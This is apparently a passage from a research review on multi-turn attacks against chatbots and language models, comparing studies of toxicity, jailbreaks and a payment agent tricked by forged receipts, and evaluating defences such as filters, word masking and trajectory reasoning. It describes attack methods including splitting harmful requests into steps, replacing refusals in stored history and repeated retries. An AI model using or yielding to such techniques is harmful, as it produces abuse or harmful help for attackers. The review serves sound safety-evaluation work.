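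A short conversation alone doesn't seem to have made DialoGPT toxic. Chen and colleagues also ran 100 five-turn conversations in which the user's messages were random non-toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, and another 100 in which they were non-toxic online comments. DialoGPT gave a toxic reply in 4% of the first set and 2% of the second. If the history had an effect in the attack conversations, it probably came from the content of the earlier turns rather than their number.

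The 205-sentence test shows that one reply to one prompt is a poor guide to what DialoGPT might write over five turns. But it provides almost no evidence on whether the earlier turns made any particular message more likely to elicit a toxic reply.

### Harassment by newer models

Newer work on toxicity often studies conversations without a single-turn comparison. In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2025) had language models play a harasser and a victim for up to ten turns. An LLM judge sorted the replies into refusals and types of harassment, such as insults and threats. Without fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 57% to 64% for Llama 3.1 8B and over 98% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Fine-tuning Llama on harassing conversations raised its attack success rate to about 96% and lowered its refusal rate from 11–13% to just over 1%.

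These are high rates of openly abusive language, and they come from much more capable models than DialoGPT. However, the harasser's instructions specified its target and goal, so this differs from a late-turn test. The results show that the models would play this role when instructed to, but not that an ordinary conversation led them into it.

Both versions of the experiment included dialogue history. The models held a full conversation in each, and one version also added an earlier toxic dialogue to the instructions. To find out what the conversation added, Padhi and colleagues would have had to give the harasser the same instructions and the victim's last message without the turns in between.

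### One harmful request or several smaller ones

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks more directly for harmful requests. It introduces HarmAmp, a benchmark of harmful projects that take several steps. In the single-turn version, the user states the whole aim in one request. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user follows a plan of about four steps. The table shows the share of 132 scenarios in which a safety classifier found a harmful answer.

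| Target model | One request | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 14.4% |

The extra chances to fail can't explain the differences for the two smaller models. If a conversation had four replies with equal and independent risks, Llama's 86.4% rate would mean a 39% risk per reply, and Qwen's 42.4% would mean 13%. Both are far above the single-request rates. GPT-5-mini's 14.4% would mean just under 4% per reply. It gave no harmful answers in the single-request test, but with 132 scenarios the 95% interval reaches 2.8%, so the extra chances could explain much more of its gap.

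Besides the history, the two versions differ in how visible the harmful aim is. It is explicit in the single request, while each of the separate steps may look like a request for ordinary help with writing or research. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the earlier turns with the effect of disguising the aim. Guo and colleagues also kept only projects that naturally split into at least three stages, and they rewrote 242 of their 432 malicious scenarios, in many cases to meet criteria like this one. This was reasonable for a study of long projects, but it selected the cases in which a conversation should help the attacker most.

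Toxic replies rarely have to be assembled from parts collected over four turns, because a model can insult someone in one sentence. The HarmAmp results are a good reason to test multi-turn requests for harmful help, but I don't expect differences of 40 or 75 points to carry over to insults.

### How much the extra tries add

*MultiBreak* reports that the advantage of multi-turn jailbreaks over single prompts grows with the number of turns. It compared the benchmark's conversations, grouped by length from two to six turns, with single prompts that had the same harmful intents. In the five categories where single prompts succeeded least often, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points.

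However, a system called ADV-LLM wrote the single prompts, while generators that the researchers had trained over several rounds wrote the conversations. The benchmark also kept only conversations that had already worked against a set of models. Some of the gap may therefore reflect better writing or stricter selection. Picking the categories with the lowest single-turn rates also exaggerates the gain, because some of those rates will have been low by chance.

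The same benchmark shows how much an attacker gains by trying again. The researchers ran each conversation up to ten times without changing its text and counted it as a success if any run worked. Against Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama Guard as the judge, the success rate for the benchmark's own conversations rose from 68.2% with one try to 93.8% with ten. For RedQueen, an older collection of multi-turn attacks, it rose from 7.0% to 33.6%, and for another called CoSafe, from 6.3% to 23.8%.

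A tester can't reliably calculate this gain from the rate for one try. If every CoSafe conversation had the same 6.3% chance of success, ten independent tries would give

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

The measured rate was half that. Some conversations probably worked often and others almost never, so repeating the latter added little. A fair single-turn comparison therefore has to run the extra tries rather than estimate their results with a formula.

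*MT-JailBench* shows how the number of tries can affect a comparison between attacks. It tested five multi-turn methods on 159 harmful requests, first with their original settings and up to 50 interactions with the target. It then limited all five to ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Finally, it counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed. The results for GPT-5 were:

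| Attack method | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack lost 35 points with fewer tries, while Crescendo lost none. When the judging was also stricter, Crescendo moved from last place to second. Much of the apparent advantage of some methods came from longer searches or a lenient judge.

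Another experiment in *MT-JailBench* supports the same conclusion. One attacker used a new strategy for each run, while another repeated a single strategy with random variation in its wording. After enough runs, they reached similar success rates. The planned variety may have helped mainly by giving the attacker more attempts.

All five methods use several turns, so these results don't show how a single prompt would do with the same budget. They do show that changing the budget can change success rates by more than the 8 to 16 points that Fan and colleagues found for the conversation history. If a study compares one single-turn try with a multi-turn attack that can retry and start over, the effect of the extra tries could easily be mistaken for an effect of the conversation.

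### When one kind of attack produces the effect

Even a comparison that keeps the final message the same can give a misleading average. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make an AI payment agent send money where it shouldn't, then replayed them against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. One replay sent only the attacker's final message, and the other sent all of the attacker's messages in order.

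No judge was needed to measure success, because a record of the agent's actions showed whether money had gone to a forbidden recipient. Uchibeke works for APort Technologies, and the study also tests a payment check based on the company's specification. The results here come from the runs without that check.

At the three levels of the contest where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs. Of these, 113 came from full message sequences at the easiest of the three levels, and 111 of those came from a single group of 103 attempts that all used a forged receipt. The earlier messages made the forged receipt much more effective, but Uchibeke found that they did not help most other kinds of attack.

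Averaged over all the attacks in this collection, full conversations were more dangerous than final messages, but that average would be of little use for predicting results on a collection without the forged receipts. The 111 transfers also aren't independent of one another, since they came from replaying variations on one idea against several models. Uchibeke therefore calculated his uncertainty ranges by resampling whole contest sessions instead of individual runs.

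Tests for toxicity and tests for unauthorised payments have the same statistical problem, even though the harms are very different and a forged receipt has no obvious equivalent in a toxicity test. Fan and colleagues have thousands of toxicity conversations, but these come from six tasks, most of which use a fixed template. If one template happens to work well on a model, hundreds of conversations will show the same effect. The differences between tasks in their results suggest that a seventh task could have changed the average considerably.

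### A fairer comparison

To measure what the earlier turns add, a tester can send the same final message in three versions:

| Version | Earlier turns |
|---|---|
| No history | None |
| Neutral history | Harmless turns, equal in number and length to the preparatory ones |
| Preparatory history | Turns that lead towards the attack |

The neutral version separates the effect of having a conversation from the effect of what the conversation says. If P is the probability of a toxic final reply, then

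P(preparatory) − P(none) = [P(neutral) − P(none)] + [P(preparatory) − P(neutral)]

Suppose the three rates are 12% with the preparatory history, 3% with the neutral history and 5% with none. The total effect is 7 points, but the preparation itself added 9, because the neutral history lowered the rate by 2. Comparing only the 12% and 5% rates would understate the effect of the preparation. Fixed Format suggests that such protective effects can be large, at least for some models.

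The neutral turns should mention the same social group as the preparatory ones, so that any classifier bias about that group affects both versions. The earlier replies should come from the same source in both versions, either the target model or a stored transcript. The final message also has to make sense on its own.

Each version needs the same number of tries. For example, a tester might sample five final replies per message in all three versions, then report the average rate of toxic replies and the share of messages that drew at least one. If the tester chose the messages because they had worked before, every version needs new samples, because reusing the successful runs would repeat the problem with the 205 sentences.

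A tester who wants to know whether conversations find more failures than single prompts should compare equal numbers of replies from the target. A hundred five-turn conversations produce 500 replies, so the single-turn test should produce 500 as well. The simplest way to get them is to send each user message from the conversations on its own. If 30 of the conversations contain a toxic reply and the separate messages produce 28 toxic replies, the conversations have found little that the single-turn test would have missed, unless the two tests produced different kinds of failure.

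When an attack splits one request into several steps, as in HarmAmp, the final message contains only part of the request, so the tester can't make the same request by sending that message alone. The tester could instead put all the steps into one long message. Both versions would then contain the same steps, and the main difference would be whether the model had answered the earlier ones before receiving the last.

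Using the same final messages in every version also allows a paired analysis. Suppose b messages get a toxic reply only with the preparatory history, c get one only without any history, and there are n messages in total. With one try per version, the difference between the rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 200 messages, b = 30 and c = 10, the history raises the rate by 10 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16. If many messages share a template, the tester should resample whole templates instead.

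Both b and c are worth reporting, as well as the difference. The history would also add 10 points if b were 20 and c were 0, but then no message would have become safer. Some changes in either direction will be random, and trying each message several times would help identify them. A net figure can also hide large changes in opposite directions. On the toxicity conversations, Gemma's average barely moved, although its rate rose by 37 points on Scattered Questions and fell by about 80 on Fixed Format.

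## What in the earlier turns changes the reply

Four main factors may explain why a message draws a toxic reply at the end of a conversation but not when sent alone. The last message may refer back to something offensive without naming it. The model may be continuing the tone or format of the conversation. Its earlier concessions may make it less likely to refuse. Or a long conversation may weaken safety training, whatever its content.

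A tester can compare these explanations by editing the history and keeping the last message fixed, because each predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Edit to the history | Predicted change in toxic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Remove the turn that says who "they" are | A large fall, while removing other turns changes little |
| Tone or format | Rewrite the earlier turns politely, on the same subject | A fall |
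| Concessions | Replace the model's earlier agreement with refusals | A fall, even with the same user messages |
| Length | Add harmless turns on an unrelated subject | A rise |

Several of these could be true at once. Tone and concessions are especially hard to separate because a toxic reply in the history both sets a tone and shows the model giving in.

The tone and format of earlier turns are the best-supported explanations for toxic replies, although the main experiment has gaps. References to earlier messages probably explain some biased replies. The history-editing experiments on concessions all concern harmful requests. Little evidence suggests that length alone matters.

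### Messages that refer back

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,053 conversations of three to ten turns, in English and Chinese. Annotators wrote the user's messages, and one of three chatbots wrote the replies. Every tested model then received these stored conversations as its history.

The annotators used seven kinds of attack. In the reference attack, the user describes the subject in neutral terms and then switches to pronouns. This attack had little effect on the four models that Cao and colleagues analysed by type of attack. False arguments, reversed requests (which ask for harmful content by claiming to want the opposite) and role play worked better.

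This seems to conflict with the large increase on Fan and colleagues' pronoun-based task, but their judge counted polite agreement as bias. The two studies also used different models, and the stored replies in SafeDialBench may have been more cautious than those Fan and colleagues' models generated during the conversation.

Reference can't be the whole explanation, because the history also raised Llama 3.1's rate on Negative Feedback, where the last message already names everything it refers to. A tester could measure the effect of reference directly by replacing "they" with the group's name and sending the message alone. If the rate then matched the rate for the full conversation, the history would have contributed only the missing name.

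### Toxic examples in the context

The most direct evidence on toxicity comes from *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models in English and four other languages or varieties used in Singapore. The prompt contained a hateful statement by speaker A, and the model had to write speaker B's reply. In some runs, the prompt began with example conversations in which B's replies were toxic. In one, B agreed with a hateful statement, and in another, B insulted A.

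GPT-4o mini classified each reply as hateful or not, and its labels matched human judgments on 93% of a sample of 400. The table shows the share of hateful replies in English and Tamil.

| Model | English, no examples | English, two examples | Tamil, no examples | Tamil, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 0.3% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 58.4% |
| SeaLLM | 2.9% | 2.3% | 14.6% | 19.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7.9% | 11.1% |
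| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Across six models and five languages, two toxic examples raised the rate in 25 of the 30 combinations, left it unchanged in four and lowered it in one. The size of the effect varied widely, and many of the increases in English were tiny.

Hu and colleagues also tried one, three and five examples. The rates didn't rise steadily with the number of examples. Llama's rate in Chinese was 14.3% with two examples but below 1% with one, three or five. GPT-4o mini's rate in Chinese was 15.3% with one example, zero with two, 15.6% with three and 52.1% with five. The runs with two examples may also have differed in another way, such as the choice of examples. The pattern is clearer without them, since the rate was higher with five examples than with one in 28 of the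 30 combinations.

These were single prompts containing invented dialogues, so the model hadn't written B's earlier replies. It may have treated the examples as instructions for playing B, which is different from being drawn into a hostile tone over several turns. The last message was also hateful, and there was no version with polite examples, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the toxicity of the examples.

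Fan and colleagues' Fixed Format task partly fills that last gap, because its harmless earlier turns made some models much less likely to give a biased final reply. If models tend to continue the pattern they are given, toxic examples should raise the rate of such replies and harmless ones should lower it. Chen and colleagues' escalating conversations also fit this explanation, but their later messages were more toxic, and that alone could have produced the toxic replies.

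Toxic examples don't always increase toxicity. In another task, Hu and colleagues asked the models to turn a hateful statement into an engaging tweet. Adding two examples of such tweets raised the share of hateful outputs in 18 of the 30 combinations and lowered it in the other 12. GPT-4o mini's rate in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, fell from 32.2% to 0.4%. Perhaps the examples made the purpose of the request obvious enough for the model to refuse.

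### Earlier refusals and concessions

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, describe an attack that makes harmful requests over up to seven turns. It gives the target a professional role and softens the wording of the request. Whenever the target refuses, the attack replaces the refusal in the stored history with a harmless reply. The attack therefore relies on the assumption that an earlier refusal would make later ones more likely.

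Li and colleagues kept the final request fixed and changed the conversation before it. Inserting a refusal at the beginning, middle or end of the history made the model less likely to comply. The effect was strongest when the refusal came late or replaced the entire first part of the conversation.

Other edits also reduced compliance, including cutting each part to 30% or 50% of its length. Shuffling the earlier parts had a substantial effect, although it left the total text almost unchanged. When the researchers kept only the last two parts, the model complied less often than when they kept only the last one. If length were the main cause, two parts should have worked better than one. Li and colleagues think the second-to-last part was merely distracting without the opening.

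The shuffled histories also made less sense, so the model may have reacted to the confusion rather than to the loss of a gradual build-up. One of the inserted refusals warned that the information might be misused, and the model might have refused because of that warning rather than to be consistent with an earlier refusal.

Comparing with refusals of unrelated requests would help separate these possibilities. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) used this kind of control to study whether models are more willing to grant a small request after refusing a large one. It sent each of nine models 60 small requests, ten times each in three conditions: alone, after a related large request, and after an unrelated large request. This made 16,200 conversations in total. The difference between the related and unrelated conditions had the same sign for all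 nine models. If the subject of the refused request made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 256 (2 × 0.5⁹). So the subject of the refused request seems to matter, not just the refusal itself.

In some products, however, the subject may matter very little. *The Violation State* (2026) tested image requests in a chatbot interface after an earlier exchange about real-estate photography and copyright. The chatbot refused 116 of 120 later requests, compared with none of 40 in fresh conversations. It refused an unrelated request for a picture of a coffee cup in all 30 affected conversations. The cause may have been a safety flag that the product stored outside the text the model reads, rather than the text itself.

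Li and colleagues' attack also depended less on the history than the editing experiments might suggest. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the full attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B 94% of the time. Removing the dialogue history lowered the rate by 25.5%, to roughly 70%. The role, the softened wording and repeated attempts were therefore enough for most of the successes.

Measurements inside the same model support this. Earlier research had identified a refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity that is strong when the model is about to refuse. The strength of this pattern was 2.35 for the original harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. About 94% of the total fall came in the first turn, before the model had made a series of concessions. The later turns may have helped keep the model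 compliant, but they added little to the fall.

For toxicity, the closest evidence on concessions is the Gopher experiment, which found only a correlation between earlier and later offensive replies.

### How much history an attack needs

Another way to study the history is to delete the beginning of a successful attack and run what remains. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, kept the last k of the attacker's messages, sent them unchanged in a new conversation and let the target write new replies. They defined the effective horizon as

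H = min{k : s_k ≥ s − ε}

Here s is the judge's score for the original attack, s_k is the score when only the last k messages remain, and ε is the largest drop in score the researchers accept. If a five-turn attack has H = 2, the last two messages can reach about the same score without the first three.

Wei and colleagues tested two attack methods, X-Teaming and TROJail, on 200 harmful behaviours, with up to five turns per attack. For successful two-turn attacks, the ratio of H to the original length averaged 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. Since this ratio can only be 0.5 or 1 for two turns, these averages imply that the last message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases, respectively. For longer attacks, the ratio averaged around 0.5 to 0.6. In a larger sample of 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, it averaged 0.51, or about two and a half messages.

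The method probably underestimates somewhat how much history an attack needs. Every shortened version is a new attempt with newly generated replies, so some short versions will succeed by luck. This can shorten the effective horizon, which is the length of the shortest version that works. An attacker may still have needed the target's replies in the deleted turns to find the messages that worked.

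These results differ from Li and colleagues' finding that a shortened history reduces compliance, but the experiments measured different things. Wei and colleagues looked for the shortest ending that still worked, while Li and colleagues applied the same cuts to every conversation. The role-play attack also puts important information in its opening, so deleting it removes much of the attack.

Wei and colleagues also continued failed attacks for up to five more turns, starting again from the highest-scoring turn. They compared keeping the full history up to that turn with keeping only the shortest ending of that history that reached the same score. The table shows the average increase in attack success rate, in percentage points, over six target models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

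| Attack method | Full history up to the best turn | Shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 10.5 | 17.4 |
| ActorBreaker | 14.2 | 19.2 |

The shortened history worked better for both methods, which suggests that longer conversations don't always make models less safe. Perhaps the deleted turns contained refusals or warnings that had made toxic replies less likely. Part of the gain could also come from the extra replays needed to find the shorter history, since each gave the attacker another chance to get a useful reply.

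### Longer conversations

Cao and colleagues report that, under attacks based on false arguments, safety scores fluctuated over the first three turns and fell significantly after the fourth. Scores fell most sharply in the ethics and aggression categories. Aggression includes threats, insults and contempt, so this result is more relevant to toxicity than most multi-turn results.

But the fall may have causes other than length. A false argument takes several messages to build, and the later ones are likely to be the most pointed. The set of conversations also changes from turn to turn, because a three-turn conversation can't contribute to the average for turn six. Every model received the same stored histories, so a model's own earlier concessions can't explain the fall, although the stored replies may contain concessions from another chatbot.

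*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* tested three open-weight models in much longer conversations. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal. The conversations started from only two prompts, one asking for specialised medical advice and the other for information about building a weapon. Llama Guard 4 judged every reply.

The study measures depth in messages, counting from zero, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the fifty-first. For the short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message from both sides and followed every branch. For the long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and prompt. The table shows the share of safe replies.

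| Model and prompt | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, the share of safe replies fell by 47 percentage points between the first and sixth replies, but by only 19 points over the next 45 replies. These rates are for individual replies, so the fall isn't due to longer conversations having more chances for an unsafe reply.

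The share of safe replies kept falling after about depth 30 to 40, even though Llama Guard rated around half or more of the simulated user's messages at those depths as safe. The messages didn't become steadily more harmful, so the harmfulness of the latest one can't fully explain the decline. The researchers think that earlier requests and concessions contributed.

They don't claim that this accumulated context was the only cause. A message that Llama Guard rates as safe can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly. The number of turns, the user's past messages and the model's past replies also grew together, so the study can't separate their effects. Because it used only two prompts, it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is.

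Testing the effect of length alone requires conversations without an adversary. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. They sent each question alone and at the end of conversations of 6, 11, 16 and 21 turns. The earlier turns contained procedural confirmations, discussion of related topics, made-up terms, or attempts to push the model towards the wrong answer.

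The procedural confirmations had nothing to do with the question, so they best isolate the effect of conversation length. As their number grew, all three models became more likely to answer correctly rather than incorrectly, although two did worse at first. As conversations with misleading turns grew longer, Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate and less likely to reply "I don't know". Phi-4-mini became slightly more accurate, and DeepSeek 7B's accuracy didn't clearly change.

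Neergaard and colleagues measured truthfulness, so their results don't rule out that harmless turns weaken safety training without making factual answers worse. The closest test for toxicity is Chen and colleagues' five-turn control with harmless user messages. It gives no evidence that conversation length makes replies more toxic, but it doesn't show what would happen after fifty turns with a current model.

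### Separating tone from concessions

A tester could separate the effect of tone from the effect of concessions by placing the same insults in different parts of the history. In the football example, one version would put insults about [club]'s supporters in the model's stored replies. The other would quote them in the user's messages and keep the model's replies polite. Both would end with the same request for a one-sentence description.

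If the two versions produced similar rates of toxic replies, and both rates were higher than after a polite history, the hostile language alone would probably be enough to raise the rate. A higher rate after the insulting replies would suggest that it matters who wrote the insults. The tester could then add a third version in which the model politely agrees that the supporters are stupid. That reply contains a concession but little hostile language, so a high rate of openly abusive final replies would point to the concession as the cause.

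## Defences that read the whole conversation

A defence needs to be measured both by how many toxic replies still get through and by how often it interrupts a harmless conversation or refuses a reasonable request. The second measurement is necessary because a chatbot that changed the subject after every message would never give a toxic reply, but nobody would want to use it.

### Filters that change the subject

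Xu and colleagues added a classifier to BlenderBot without altering the bot. The classifier checks both the user's latest message and the bot's draft reply, using the earlier messages as context. If it flags either one, the system discards the draft and sends a replacement. This can be a stock apology saying the bot isn't sure what to say, or an invitation to discuss a different topic, picked at random from 1,087 harmless ones. The replacement also takes the draft's place in the dialogue history, where a toxic draft might have led to more toxic replies.

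The best version of the classifier was trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations and older collections of offensive messages. On adversarial conversations kept out of the training data, its F1 score for unsafe messages, which combines precision and recall, was 80.8 out of 100. A classifier of the same size that wasn't trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue scored 60.7, and one trained on it without the earlier turns scored 78.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on attacks against bots, and only 2.5 points came from context. Context may matter more in late-turn tests, where the final message and the reply can each look harmless without the earlier turns.

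The table compares several versions of BlenderBot. The first column of results gives the share of safe replies to the 180 stored attack dialogues. The second is based on raters who read ordinary chats with two bots and chose the one they would prefer for a long conversation. The third shows how often each bot changed the subject in those chats.

| Version of BlenderBot | Safe replies under attack | Preferred to the standard version | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
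|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.0% | – | – |
| Filter without adversarial training data | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Filter with adversarial training data | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Filter for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| First and third filters together | 92.2% | 50% | 8.0% |
| Fine-tuned to change the subject, no filter | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Trained from scratch to change the subject, no filter | 68.3% | 45% | 0.0% |

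The filter trained on adversarial data let through ten unsafe replies in 180 dialogues, which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 10%. None of the bots in those dialogues used this filter, so the attackers hadn't been looking for its weaknesses. In one failure, a user politely asked whether the bot had a least favourite country, and the bot answered that it lived in the US and hated it there.

Raters liked the bot with this filter about as much as the standard one, since 47% is within the range of chance. However, the filter changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies in these chats, so the raters were mostly comparing BlenderBot with itself. The filter therefore rarely disturbs ordinary small talk, but the test didn't measure how people feel when they describe being insulted at work and the bot changes the subject.

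The topic filter, which avoids subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice, was the only filter that raters clearly disliked. But the topic filter and a safety filter together changed the subject just as often without lowering raters' preference. Xu and colleagues couldn't explain this, and the low score for the topic filter alone may be partly chance.

### Training the safe reply into the model

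The last two rows of the table show bots that need no filter after training. To prepare the training data, Xu and colleagues ran a classifier over a large collection of conversations. Wherever it flagged the user's last message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then trained the model on the altered conversations in the usual way.

A model like this takes less computing power to run than one with a separate classifier, and someone who downloads it can't simply switch the filter off. But the fine-tuned version was less safe, giving safe replies to 75.6% of the attacks, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier was used as a filter.

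The wording of the safe reply affected how much people liked the bot. When Xu and colleagues trained the model to give the stock answer instead of changing the subject, raters preferred standard BlenderBot by 60% to 40%. Changing the subject may have seemed less evasive because it gave the user something to talk about.

An easier test can be misleading. The version trained from scratch was the least safe of the trained-in versions under attack, but on 2,000 conversations from Reddit, it changed the subject 97.2% of the time, and a toxicity classifier flagged only 0.1% of its replies, the best result of any trained-in version.

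### Repairing the reply

Changing the subject prevents an insult but also leaves the user's question unanswered. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi and colleagues tried to remove the cause of the toxic reply and let the conversation continue. Suppose a user asks, "Why are [club]'s supporters so [insult A]?" and the bot drafts the reply, "Because they're all [insult B]." The defence then works as follows:

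1. Toxic-bert, the toxicity classifier, flags the draft.
2. A tool that estimates how much each word contributed to the classifier's decision picks out [insult B].
3. A second tool estimates which word in the user's message led the bot to write [insult B], and picks out [insult A].
4. The system hides that word, so the bot receives "Why are [club]'s supporters so [blank]?" and writes a new reply, such as "Because they won on Saturday."
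5. Toxic-bert checks the new reply. If it passes, the system sends it. Otherwise, the process repeats and hides another word.

Hiding a single word was always enough for every attack except the universal trigger with the language-model term, where about 10% of cases required hiding two or three.

According to Toxic-bert, both the masking defence and changing the subject removed every toxic reply. The masking defence was almost certain to do so because it repeats until Toxic-bert no longer classifies the reply as toxic, so the other classifiers provide a better test. When Mehrabi and colleagues applied one round of masking to GPT-2's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts, toxic continuations fell by 81% according to Toxic-bert, but by only 31% according to Perspective and 23% according to the safety classifier. In many of these texts, masking probably removed the words that made Toxic-bert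 classify them as toxic but left others that the stricter classifiers still detected.

One round of masking also removed 70% of the toxic replies to attacks the researchers wrote themselves. Only about a tenth of those attacks had worked before masking, so this figure may be based on a small number of replies.

Human raters compared the two defences on 27 conversations each. They rated the repaired replies highest for fluency and relevance, and the subject changes much less relevant. The low relevance is expected because the new topics are chosen at random, but it confirms that users would notice the interruption.

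Mehrabi and colleagues also tried hiding the attacker's original trigger words, which a real defender wouldn't know. This removed between 0% and 77% of the toxic replies, depending on the attack. Tracing the toxic word back worked better because other words in the attack message could also provoke the bot.

The tracing covers only the user's latest message. If the insult came from a hostile tone in earlier turns, hiding a word in the last message might leave the main cause in place. The method also needs a recognisably toxic word to start from. It would do nothing about the earlier reply "Yes, all of them", because Toxic-bert would not classify it as toxic.

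### Defences against an escalating attacker

Chen and colleagues tested a safety filter against their attack chatbot. They ran the filter on the target's replies, removed the ones it flagged and recalculated the toxic-reply rate. These are the results for the attack chatbot trained on fully sorted sentences:

| Target model | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-small | 60% | 10% |
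| BlenderBot-large | 33% | 2% |
| DialoGPT-large | 41% | 9% |

The filter removed most of the toxic replies, but the attacker still succeeded in about one conversation in ten against two of the models. These conversations started with sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. The selected openers had made the attack stronger without a filter, so they might also have left more toxic replies after filtering.

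The paper's introduction gives lower figures of 5.1%, 2.3% and 2.5% for the three models as non-toxic-to-toxic rates. The results table and accompanying text give the same numbers as toxic-reply rates, averaged over four ways of arranging the attacker's training data. Including arrangements that hardly worked even without a filter makes the defence look stronger. The 2.5% for DialoGPT-large also can't be right if the other results are, because two of its four rates were 2% and 9%, which put the average at 2.75% or more.

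Chen and colleagues seem to have applied the filter after the conversations ended. In a live system, the replacement reply would enter the history instead of the toxic one, which could change the rest of the conversation. They warn that filtering may make a chatbot's ordinary replies worse, but they measured only toxicity in their defence tests.

They also tested knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Earlier work on single prompts had suggested that this could reduce toxicity. Against the attack chatbot trained on sorted sentences, the large original BlenderBot gave a toxic reply in 33% of conversations, the medium-sized distilled version in 5%, and the small distilled version in 60%. Distillation trains a model to copy another model's replies without favouring the safe ones, so there is little reason to expect it to be a reliable defence.

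### Reasoning about where the conversation is going

Several methods are called TRACE. The one that Miah and colleagues published in August 2026 is *TRACE: Trajectory Aware Reasoning for Multi-Turn Adversarial Conversation Evaluation*. It trains a model to write a short assessment of the conversation before each reply:

1. List any signs of manipulation, from a set of 11 that includes gradual escalation, splitting a task into harmless-looking parts and exploiting an earlier refusal.
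2. Make the best case that the user's intentions are harmless and the best case that they are harmful, and score how plausible each one is from 1 to 10.
3. Rate the overall risk from 1 to 5.
4. Answer normally at a risk of 1 or 2, answer with caution at 3, and refuse at 4 or 5.

Considering both a harmless and a harmful interpretation of a message is meant to stop the model from refusing as soon as a sensitive subject comes up. A question about poisons could come from a novelist or a poisoner, and the earlier turns may help the model tell which.

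In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate assessments written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with suitable replies. In the second, it practised on further conversations, including the 600 sensitive but harmless dialogues described earlier, and received rewards for accurate assessments and appropriate replies. Refusing a request that deserved a full answer lowered the model's score as much as giving a harmful reply, so it couldn't score well by refusing everything.

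Miah and colleagues tested the result with seven multi-turn attack methods on 120 harmful requests. They measured needless refusal with 2,327 prompts that sound sensitive but are safe to answer. The table shows the average attack success rate and the average share of safe prompts that got a full answer.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.9% | 93.0% |
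| Llama Guard 3 as a filter | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| STAIR, which reasons about individual prompts | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE, first training stage only | 29.0% | 90.1% |
| TRACE, both stages | 14.5% | 93.3% |

STAIR stopped more than half of the attacks that worked on the undefended model, but it also failed to fully answer almost half of the safe prompts. TRACE did better on both measures. The second training stage halved the attack success rate and made the model more willing to answer safe prompts. That stage introduced the rewards and the sensitive dialogues together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the dialogues contributed.

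TRACE also worked against two attack methods absent from its training data, each of which succeeded about 20% of the time. An attacker who knew the list of 11 signs might do better by avoiding them.

The main drawback is extra computation. The model wrote an average of 251 tokens of reasoning before each reply in ordinary conversations and 521 under attack. For a chatbot that usually answers in a sentence or two, the reasoning could be several times longer than the reply.

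The test of needless refusal used only safe prompts sent alone, so it did not check whether the 600 training dialogues prevent refusals late in a sensitive conversation, as they were meant to. Miah and colleagues did find that the model almost never flagged signs of manipulation in harmless multi-turn conversations. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often the model refused.

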